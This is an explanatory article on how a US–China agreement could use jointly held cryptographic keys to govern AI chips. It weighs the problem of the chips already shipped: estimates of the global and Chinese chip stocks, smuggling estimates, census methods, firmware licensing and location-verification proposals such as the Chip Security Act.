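# Existing AI chips and the risk of cheating in a US–China agreement on chip keys

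## Joint control of chip keys and the chips it would not reach

Joint control of chip keys is a proposed way to enforce an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI). The United States and China would each hold a secret cryptographic key, and the specialised chips that train and run AI models would accept new governing software only if both governments had approved it, so neither could loosen the rules alone. No such agreement exists as of December 2026, although engineers and policy researchers have worked out many of the parts. The difficulty is that the keys would control only chips designed to check for them, and every AI chip now in service was made before any such keys existed.

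### How a key controls a chip

AI chips, or AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100 and Huawei's Ascend, are processors for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a model, which takes so many calculations that developers of the largest models link thousands of accelerators together and run them for weeks or months. Ordinary processors can do the same calculations, but far too slowly. Chips appeal to arms controllers because training depends on this scarce equipment, which has to be made in a factory, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm in seconds.

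Every accelerator runs firmware, the low-level software that starts the chip and controls its functions. Chip makers already protect firmware with digital signatures, and joint custody would build on that practice. The maker generates two linked numbers, a signing key that it keeps secret and a public key that anyone may see. It fixes the public key permanently in the chip's hardware, for instance by burning microscopic fuses. To release firmware, the maker reduces the file to a short digital fingerprint and uses the signing key to compute a signature from it. At start-up, a small, unchangeable program on the chip recomputes the fingerprint, checks the signature against it with the public key, and runs the firmware only if they match. Altering one character of the file changes the fingerprint, so the check fails. Knowing the public key doesn't help anyone forge a signature, because nobody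 knows a practical way to derive the signing key from it.

A valid signature shows who approved a file, but not whether the file restricts the chip's user. Two proposals describe how it could. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sketched a security module for all high-performance data-centre AI chips. The module would block a chip that lacked valid, up-to-date firmware or, where the rules required one, a current operating licence, which the chip's user would have to renew periodically. Much of the technology was already on the market in 2024. iPhones use on-chip mechanisms to keep out unauthorised applications, and Google uses them to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. But commercial versions usually cannot withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to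 the hardware, such as a government that wants to escape a treaty and has the chips on its own soil. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to harden them.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design made with state adversaries in mind. Each AI chip would be sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the "guarantee processor", which sits between the chip and the outside world and can inspect everything going in and out. Breaking the enclosure would wipe the secret keys inside and could destroy the chip. The guarantee processor would block the chip unless its owner installed a firmware update at set intervals, such as every three months. Changes to the rules would need the signatures of certain key states, or of a large majority of the participants. Joint key custody between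 the United States and China is the two-state case of this idea. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is feasible, but expect the physical security and the verification software to take several years.

### An example with two signatures

Suppose that each chip in a new generation of accelerators leaves the factory with two fixed public keys, one American and one Chinese. Each government keeps the matching signing key to itself. The current firmware, version 7, limits how many chips may work together on one training run. The US government wants a higher limit and prepares version 8. Engineers from both countries read the source code and confirm that it produces the file they have received. The American key-holder signs the file, but the Chinese key-holder refuses. When an operator in Ohio tries to load version 8, the chip rejects it because it lacks the Chinese signature.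 Version 7 therefore stays in force in both countries.

Each government already has a veto over changes to the rules. An expiry date would give it more power. If a firmware version lapses after ninety days unless both governments renew it, either one can stop every governed chip in the world by declining to sign, including the chips on which the other's economy runs. But without an expiry date, chips could keep running old firmware with known security flaws, and an operator who wanted to exploit a flaw could refuse the update that fixed it. Negotiators would have to weigh both dangers when choosing the interval. Petrie and colleagues would make it adjustable, so that it could be shortened or lengthened as circumstances required.

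The expiry date also makes motives harder to judge. A government that feared a sudden refusal to renew would have a reason to keep some ungoverned chips in reserve even if it meant to honour the agreement. An inspector who found the reserve could not tell whether it was kept as insurance or in preparation for a breach.

### Four groups of chips outside the keys

The two-signature rule binds a chip only if the chip has hardware that enforces the check, the public keys in that hardware are the jointly held ones, and the chip is running the jointly approved firmware. A chip that fails any of these conditions is ungoverned, meaning that the parties cannot use the agreement's keys to monitor or restrict it, because it can run without the jointly signed firmware. Ungoverned chips fall into four groups, each of which requires different work from a verifier.

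The first group is declared chips made before the mechanism existed. Their owner has reported them, and the other side can visit the building and count the racks, but neither side can control them through the keys. Negotiators can try to make up for this by retrofitting, which means adding monitoring or restrictions to a chip or its surroundings after it has shipped. Until they do, the agreement depends on watching these chips from outside.

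Another group is hidden chips, which makers shipped before the agreement and holders did not declare. They may be in a warehouse, in an undeclared data centre, or with a smuggler's customer. A hidden H100 is physically identical to a declared one, but its manufacture and sale left records, so a verifier can compare what the makers sold with what the parties declared and ask about the difference. Production adds no new chips to this group, but the group can still grow if somebody removes chips from a declared site or defeats the mechanism on a governed chip without being noticed.

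Chips made in secret after the agreement leave no ordinary sales record, and a working production line can replace chips as they wear out. Petrie and colleagues therefore conclude that inspectors would probably have to monitor all relevant chip factories (fabs), and that an international body would keep a register of powerful AI chips. They also concede that a state able to make its own chips could gradually leave the agreement by resuming production without the mechanism. A veto over firmware therefore binds a country only as long as it depends on chips that contain the veto.

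The last group consists of chips whose maker never placed its signing key in joint custody. These chips may be new and declared, with a signature check that works perfectly, but a chip that carries only Nvidia's or Huawei's public key accepts whatever that company signs, regardless of what the two governments have agreed. The same would be true of chips from a manufacturer in a third country that stayed outside the agreement. Even if a company surrenders its existing key, it cannot easily prove that no copy remains, because a signing key is just a number. Both governments can avoid that doubt by generating new keys under joint supervision for the maker to build into new chips, but this does nothing for chips that already have the old public key in their fuses.

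Petrie and colleagues accept that some concentrations of computing power will always escape a system like theirs, which they expect to govern only the most computationally demanding frontier of AI development. They foresee rogue actors stockpiling consumer graphics cards or chips without the mechanism, and suggest that intelligence agencies with AI support could stop them before they did real harm. That may be reasonable for a criminal group, but it applies poorly when the hoarder is one of the two key-holders, because that country's own security services would be guarding the stockpile.

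### Breakout, and how to measure it

In arms control, breakout is a party's move from compliance to forbidden capability. Here, covert breakout means secretly building forbidden AI capability with chips the other side does not know about, and overt breakout means openly leaving the agreement and using every available chip.

The four groups of chips matter differently in covert and overt breakout. Old chips in a declared data centre are of little use for covert breakout while inspectors are watching them, but their owner could use them as soon as it expelled the inspectors. Hidden chips and secretly made ones are useful for both kinds of breakout. In an overt breakout, the other government would stop renewing the licences of governed chips, so the departing party could count on those chips only until their current licences ran out, unless its engineers could defeat the enclosures.

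Analysts compare stocks of different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100. A chip with half that capacity counts as 0.5. The unit is convenient but somewhat crude, because it leaves out differences in memory and in the speed of the links between chips. These differences matter because ten thousand H100e in one building can do things that the same number spread across fifty cellars cannot.

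The work that chips do is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is the total number it uses. An H100 can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> of them per second in a number format common in training, though real training runs get perhaps 40% of the theoretical rate. Ten thousand H100e running for thirty days, or about 2.6 million seconds, would therefore deliver

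10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

Half as many chips would reach the same total in sixty days. A limit on the size of training runs therefore restrains a cheat only if chips or time are also limited. A party with a small hidden stock can make up for it by training for longer, if the chips keep working and nobody finds them.

A negotiator mainly needs to know how large, long-lived and well hidden the uncovered stock must be before a party does better by cheating than by keeping the agreement. These three properties are hard to combine. A large stock in use draws a lot of electricity and gives off heat, which makes it harder to hide. Chips in storage are much easier to hide, but they train nothing while newer chips overtake them. Some leakage is certain, but an agreement could survive it if the leaked stock were too small or too short-lived to be worth the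 risk of discovery. The threshold for cheating also depends on what each side expects to gain from winning and lose from being caught.

### Where US–China talks stand

The two governments have begun to talk about AI risk, but their talks are still far from joint control of chip keys. Xi Jinping paid a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list of results. The seventh item is a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. None of the other items, which include tariffs and narcotics, concerns the control of chips or keys. The White House announced the same dialogue and channel under the name "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026),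 in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

Shortly before the next summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the dialogue as a place to share testing methods and set up the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither task would require a government to reveal where its chips are.

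Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, which says Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against its safety risks and keep it under human control. Trump told reporters that the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Thorbecke (2026) noted in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Bessent later said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This commitment concerns conduct, and neither government has explained how the other could check it. The same week, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to the headline of Euronews'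 *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

The two countries are still adversaries over chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the big disputes that remained after the meeting. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. AsiaOne reported Bessent as saying that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese buyers were ordering few of them while China tried to develop its own range. If that continues, more of China's chips will come from Chinese makers, and an agreement that secured only the American companies' keys would cover a smaller share of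 them each year.

As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor China has published an agreement on AI chips or their keys. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where unresolved issues include tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

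## Counting the AI chips already shipped

An agreement on chip keys would have to begin with a baseline inventory listing the type, owner and location of every AI chip in existence on the day the agreement took effect. Inspectors who later found an undeclared chip would need the inventory to work out whether the holder had hidden the chip from the start, made it since, or taken it from a declared site. No public inventory exists. A few research groups have published estimates based on company accounts, customs data and court documents. These estimates are fairly reliable for the world as a whole but much less so for China.

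### The world stock

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, uses earnings reports, company disclosures and press coverage to add up AI chip sales by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a world total of more than 15 million H100e in January 2026. A few months later, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, quoted an Epoch total of 20 million.

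Even the later figure is well out of date. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which summarises data up to November 2026, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months (about 2.5 times a year). Total capacity grew 2.6 times in the latest year. If the stock was about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 and kept growing at that rate, it will reach about 50 million by the end of 2026. This is an extrapolation, but recent shipments make it plausible. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter.

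Growth from 20 to 50 million H100e would average 2.5 million a month. Each month of negotiation would add more ungoverned computing power than China had on its own soil at the end of 2025, roughly 2 million H100e.

H100e figures understate some chips because they leave out memory. Epoch AI converts chips by dividing their peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. By this measure, Nvidia's H20, which was designed to comply with US export limits, counts as only about 0.15 H100e. But the H20 has unusually fast memory, and ChinaTalk argues that it may beat the H100 at running finished models, as opposed to training them. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which appear in the tables as only 224,000 H100e. An inventory would therefore have to record chips by model and convert the counts later.

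### Location, ownership and use

"China's chips" could mean chips inside China, chips Chinese companies own, or chips they use. Inspectors need to know where a chip is because they need permission to enter the building. Ownership determines who must file the declaration, and use determines who gains the capability.

About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI derives these shares mainly from customs records. The American share of new capacity rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the data (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China has a larger share of the number of chips, about 18%, because it relies more on weaker models. Inspectors count chips, so a Chinese inventory would take more work per unit of computing power than an American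 one.

According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If those five companies declared their chips honestly, the inventory would cover most of the world's AI computing power, although some of their chips are in data centres outside the United States.

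Rented chips complicate the count most for China. Epoch AI credits a rented chip to the cloud company that owns it, so it does not count a cluster in Malaysia as Chinese even if a Beijing laboratory uses it full-time. The US government has trouble tracking these rentals too. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in August 2026 a US agency was still mapping how Chinese firms legally rent Nvidia chips overseas. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud providers what share of their computing power served Chinese companies, and none would say.

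Chips rented abroad pose a smaller breakout risk than chips at home, because their owner or the host government can cut off a tenant. They still belong in the inventory, because they can later move to China and a two-party agreement gives inspectors no right to enter a building in a third country such as Malaysia.

### Building up China's total

ChinaTalk adds together four sources to estimate a total of 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The last column of the table shows the top of each range divided by the bottom, as a rough measure of uncertainty.

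| Source of computing power | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 1.4 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 2.0 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 7.0 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 3.0 |

Legal imports are the easiest to count because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. Nearly half the total is H20s. Most of the rest is A100s and H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China before the United States tightened its rules in October 2022 and October 2023.

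Huawei's roughly 1.25 million Ascend 910B and 910C processors account for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e of Chinese-made chips. Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon, Hygon and several smaller firms supply the rest. The unit counts are reasonable, but ChinaTalk is less sure that the chips perform as specified. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* has a similar reservation, finding that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least on paper.

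Without the rented chips, the table leaves about 1.8 million H100e inside China. Epoch AI's figures give almost the same number, and 10% of a world stock of 20 million would be 2 million. ChinaTalk's second estimate, based on the computing power that Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models, also came to about 2.8 million with rentals included. The similar results are encouraging, but ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within a factor of ten, and its total doesn't account for chips that have burned out.

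A reader of the article pointed to a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaFLOPS (10<sup>15</sup> operations per second) at the end of 2025. If the official meant 16-bit arithmetic, this equals about 1.6 million H100e, which fits the estimates well, but if the official meant 8-bit, it equals only half as many. A treaty declaration that gave a total without the number format would be ambiguous in the same way.

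### Estimating the smuggled chips

The most detailed study of smuggling is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026). It estimates that smugglers had brought a median of 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's. At the top of the interval, smuggled chips would make up most of China's computing power.

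Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling in two ways, one based on chips leaving the legitimate supply chain and the other on chips reaching buyers in China. Both methods use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and calculates the result, to see how widely the results spread.

The diversion method starts from a database of indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. The alleged diversions add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two cases make up nine-tenths of that total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a front company. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose data centres seemed to hold about 50,000 fewer chips than it had imported. Epoch AI lowers the total to account for allegations that may be false and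 shipments that may never have reached China, then raises it to account for undetected cases.

Most of the uncertainty comes from scaling up the detected diversions to estimate the total. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have detected about 25% of the diverted computing power, with a 90% interval of 10% to 80% (a footnote gives 60% as the upper end). Suppose that, after all the markdowns, 150,000 H100e of the alleged diversions really arrived in China. The true total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 600,000 at 25%, and 1.5 million at 10%. No direct evidence shows which rate is right. Epoch AI based its central value partly on research on tax evasion, where authorities catch about 25%, and corporate fraud, where they catch about 33%. It expects a higher rate than in drug smuggling because a caught chip smuggler's accounts reveal earlier deals.

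The resale method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Newspaper investigations in 2024 found between 70 and 100 sellers, and Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 for that year. Annual sales per seller could range from about 200 to 12,000 chips. Some buyers arrange their own imports, so Epoch AI also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through sellers that a journalist could find.

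The diversion method gives a median of about 530,000 H100e, and the resale method gives 700,000. Epoch AI combined them by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on diversion. It acknowledges that averaging narrows the interval. The combined lower end is 290,000, which is higher than the lower end of either method alone (180,000 and 230,000). The narrower interval would be justified if the two methods' errors were independent, but both rely on some of the same cases and press reports, so the true range is probably wider than the published one.

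Earlier estimates are similar. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk extended that work through 2025 and arrived at 452,000 H100e. Much of the gap between ChinaTalk's estimate and Epoch AI's exists because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell models. The three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale model from CNAS. They are also sensitive to news, and the Supermicro case alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

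Counts based only on documented chips are far smaller. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched procurement records, trade data and company registers. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. C4ADS says these findings almost certainly understate the true volume, since it counted only chips that the documents named. The records are good evidence that restricted chips still reach China, including institutions with defence ties, but they cannot show whether the total is 300,000 or 1.6 million.

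Estimates from trade statistics depend less on who gets caught. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) claim in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If each chip, with its share of servers and cooling, draws between one and two kilowatts, that is 750,000 to 1.5 million chips, well above Epoch AI's median count for the period to the end of 2025. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells the data behind the claim and has published only part of it, so the figure deserves less weight than Epoch AI's.

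### How a census would work

A census would treat chips like money in an audit:

chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips declared − chips scrapped − chips in transit

Chipmakers would supply the initial count, ideally as a list of serial numbers. Owners would declare what chips they hold and where, and inspectors would visit a random sample of sites to check the chips there against the list. Customs records would help trace chips from makers to owners.

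Nvidia has already tried to count shipped chips on a small scale. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of them (Grunewald 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it did not say how many it found there. Two of the eight data centre operators Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

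The location of Megaspeed's missing chips makes a large difference to the smuggling estimates, because those chips account for about 40% of the computing power in Epoch AI's database. If a manufacturer with full sales records cannot settle publicly where one customer's chips are, two rival governments would find it much harder to agree on where millions of chips are.

A chipmaker's records usually trace a chip only as far as an early buyer. Nvidia sells to server builders, who sell to distributors and cloud companies, and a chip may change hands several times after that. For example, Chinese financing documents suggest that Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, which bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents. Google and Amazon build chips largely for their own data centres, so a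 foreign verifier has fewer sales records to check them against.

Customers can easily falsify their declarations, but inspectors can check them against physical facts. In the Supermicro case, a Bangkok company reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Running them would take more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts. An inspector who compared purchases with electricity supply would have questioned the order.

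Customs records have different flaws. Taiwan records where it ships goods, while China records where they were made. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia therefore counts as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's data and as an import from Taiwan in China's. Partly for this reason, China's figure for server imports from Taiwan is 75 times Taiwan's figure for server exports to China, according to Nanos and colleagues. The product codes also don't separate AI servers from ordinary ones, so analysts have to infer the difference from the average price, which exceeds $350,000 for some of the servers that reach China through Malaysia and Indonesia. Huawei chips that stay in China leave no customs record.

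The subtraction is also sensitive to small errors, because the number of missing chips is a small difference between two very large numbers. If the makers' total were 20 million H100e and wrong by 2%, the error would be 400,000 H100e, nearly as much as ChinaTalk's estimate of all AI chips smuggled into China. Better paperwork would reduce this problem but not remove it. Serial numbers help because they let inspectors look for particular chips instead of comparing totals.

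CNAS proposed two rules for export enforcement that would also help with a census of chips. Owners would have to notify the US government whenever a controlled chip was exported or changed hands, and chip designers would add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China. Tavenner (2026) reports in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that such location checks have gained support among US policymakers. An agreement could apply both rules to both countries. The owner of a hidden chip would keep it offline, but its serial number would then go on a list of chips that never report, and its first recorded buyer would have to explain where it went.

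### Sales to China now

Every chip that either country installs before a mechanism exists adds to the inventory. US policy on sales to China has changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the United States required licences for the H20, which halted sales. It lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case.

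Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That was about 2% of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia earned from data centres that quarter. On 17 November Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping these products to China. Kress did not explain why, or say whether the halt was permanent.

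Grunewald estimated on 11 November that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China since December 2025. Nvidia's revenue figure of $2.4 billion, published six days later, suggests that this may be low. It works out to $60,000 per chip, more than twice the manufacturer's price that Epoch AI's database implies for an H100. Unless much of the revenue came from other equipment, the true number could be nearer 80,000 or 100,000, which would still be small compared with the smuggling estimates.

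The US government is also closing the rental route. The Commerce Department's November rule limits overseas data centres and adds licence requirements for five countries with a high risk of diversion, most of them in Southeast Asia, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*. On 23 November the department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on its trade blacklist. As a side effect, these restrictions make any future census harder. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are now trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and every resale moves a chip one step further from the buyer in the maker's records.

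### Who holds the ungoverned chips

The United States holds most of the chips that joint keys could not reach. If it has 72% of a stock of 20 million H100e, it holds about 14 million, compared with roughly 2 million in China. The ratio will depend on policy as well as on how many chips China can make. Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, projects that the stock in the United States in 2027 will be 6 times what is available to Chinese firms, including rented chips, or 12 times if export controls are strictly enforced.

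China's count, however, is the least certain. Smuggled chips alone could amount to anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, and the difference between those figures is more than half of China's whole domestic stock. American negotiators would therefore have good reason to doubt any total that Beijing declared. Chinese negotiators would worry about errors in the American count. A 5% error would be about 700,000 H100e, slightly more than Epoch AI's median estimate for everything smuggled into China, and a Chinese verifier would depend mostly on American companies' records to find it.

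Selling smuggled Nvidia chips is not illegal within China, but a Chinese company that declared them by serial number would help US prosecutors trace its suppliers. Unless the agreement barred the use of declarations as evidence in export-control cases, even a company that didn't want to cheat would have a reason to leave those chips off its list.

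## Bringing shipped chips under control

A census would show the two governments where most old AI chips are, but it would not give the joint keys control over them. Engineers have proposed new firmware, sealed enclosures, and monitoring equipment for the data centres that house the chips. Under one draft treaty, the chips would be gathered at declared sites, and any that inspectors could not monitor would be switched off. All of these options require someone to declare or find the chips first.

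### Licensing by firmware update

Changing a chip's firmware is the cheapest option because the hardware stays the same. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposes a firmware update that would stop a chip unless its owner kept supplying it with licences. Each licence is a small signed file that names one chip and gives it an allowance, such as 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles. An H100 runs at roughly 1.7 billion cycles per second, so that licence would last about a week. When the chip starts, the firmware checks that the regulator signed the licence, that the licence is for this chip, and that it hasn't been used before. The firmware then counts down the allowance and halts the chip at zero. The design could require several regulators to sign each licence, so it would also work with two governments.

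For this, the chip's hardware must verify firmware signatures, include some memory that the owner cannot rewrite, and provide rollback protection, a counter that records the oldest firmware version the chip will accept. The counter can only go up, so an owner who has installed the update cannot go back to the old version. Nvidia's product brief implies that the H100 has all three features but does not indicate how much protected memory is free. Petrie guesses tens or hundreds of bits.

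The number of spare bits matters because the simplest way to stop an owner from reusing licences uses at least one bit per licence. A chip with 100 spare bits and a five-year life would need licences that last about 18 days each. With 20 spare bits, each licence would have to last three months, so the chip might keep running for that long after a government stopped issuing licences. Petrie's evidence covers only the H100. Makers publish little about the security of their AI chips, so the makers would have to confirm whether other models, including Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and Huawei's Ascends, have the same features.

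The maker has to sign the update, because the chip rejects firmware without the maker's signature. The holder then has to install it. If the holder declines, the old firmware keeps passing the start-up check, because it has no expiry date and the chip's version counter never advances. The chip then stays uncontrolled for as long as it works. Petrie suggests that governments could compel installation by law, or make it a condition of buying more chips or keeping the warranty. Those incentives might persuade a cloud company, but someone holding smuggled chips has probably lost the warranty already. Inspectors could check compliance through remote attestation, in which the chip uses its own secret key to sign a statement of which firmware it is running.

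The maker's key also limits how far an update can restore joint control. An updated chip would store the two governments' public keys in its firmware instead of its hardware. Only the maker's signature protects the firmware, so whoever controls the maker's signing key could approve a later version without the licence check. This gives the United States an advantage with the Nvidia chips on its soil, because Nvidia is an American company under American law. China would have the same advantage with Huawei's chips. The update would be most reliable on Nvidia chips in China, because the Chinese government does not hold the key that could undo it. But Beijing would have to let an American company's firmware control whether those chips run.

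Petrie estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, and that deployment could follow within a year of starting. These are rough guesses, made without access to the chips' internal designs. In 2021 Nvidia restricted cryptocurrency mining on some graphics cards. Petrie thinks licensing would probably be simpler than that restriction, because the chip would not have to recognise what kind of work it was doing.

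The design has two main weaknesses. If the maker signs a version with a security flaw, owners can keep using that version indefinitely by not installing the fix. And because the hardware is unchanged, the licence check is vulnerable to physical attack. Petrie expects such attacks to require expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. That would hold back most smugglers, but probably not a government.

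A later design would remove this weakness in new chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of tiny security circuits into each accelerator. Each circuit would perform a small but essential operation, such as routing data, only if it had a recent licence. The allowance would start at zero whenever the chip was switched on. A thief who bypassed a few circuits would gain nothing, because the rest would still corrupt the calculation. Each circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The authorising public keys would be part of the circuit itself, so the maker could not change them after the chip left the factory. But nobody can add these circuits to a finished chip, so every generation that ships without them adds to the stock of chips that can use only the weaker firmware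 version.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Governments and chip makers have so far put more effort into locating chips than into licensing them. In the most promising method, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is.

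The US agency that enforces export controls has very limited resources for tracking chips through long supply chains, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Location checks would help it pick out suspicious cases to investigate, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared timed signals with alternatives such as video inspections and satellite positioning. Tavenner reports that only timed signals and physical inspections met their standards for security and accuracy. In the researchers' simulations of more than 10 million scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did.

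Some monitoring software is already available. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia also reportedly requires cloud providers in Southeast Asia to join a monitoring programme if they want official partner status, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

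The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on exported chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed it in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

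A House committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026, and in November negotiators were considering it for the annual defence bill, with a final text expected in December. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of bills to tighten controls on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Under the House committee's version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. Periodic audits at the buyer's site would count as a mechanism, so the department would not have to choose timed signals. Rehman objects that audits on a predictable schedule would give a cheat time to move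 chips before the auditors arrived.

Even if Congress passes the bill, it will do little for an agreement on joint keys. It covers exports, so it leaves out the roughly 14 million H100e in the United States. Under the committee's wording, a chip already installed abroad would apparently be covered only if it moved or changed hands. The bill also would not require anyone to be able to switch a chip off. An earlier version says it may not be read as requiring a kill switch or a geographical lock, according to *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had proposed geographical locks in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which would disable or restrict a chip that entered an unauthorised area. They expected the locks to reduce the number of working smuggled chips but not to stop smuggling completely.

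Location checks would still help inspectors notice if somebody removed chips from a declared data centre. They would not show what the chips were being used for, and a chip kept offline would not respond to them.

### Recall and refitting

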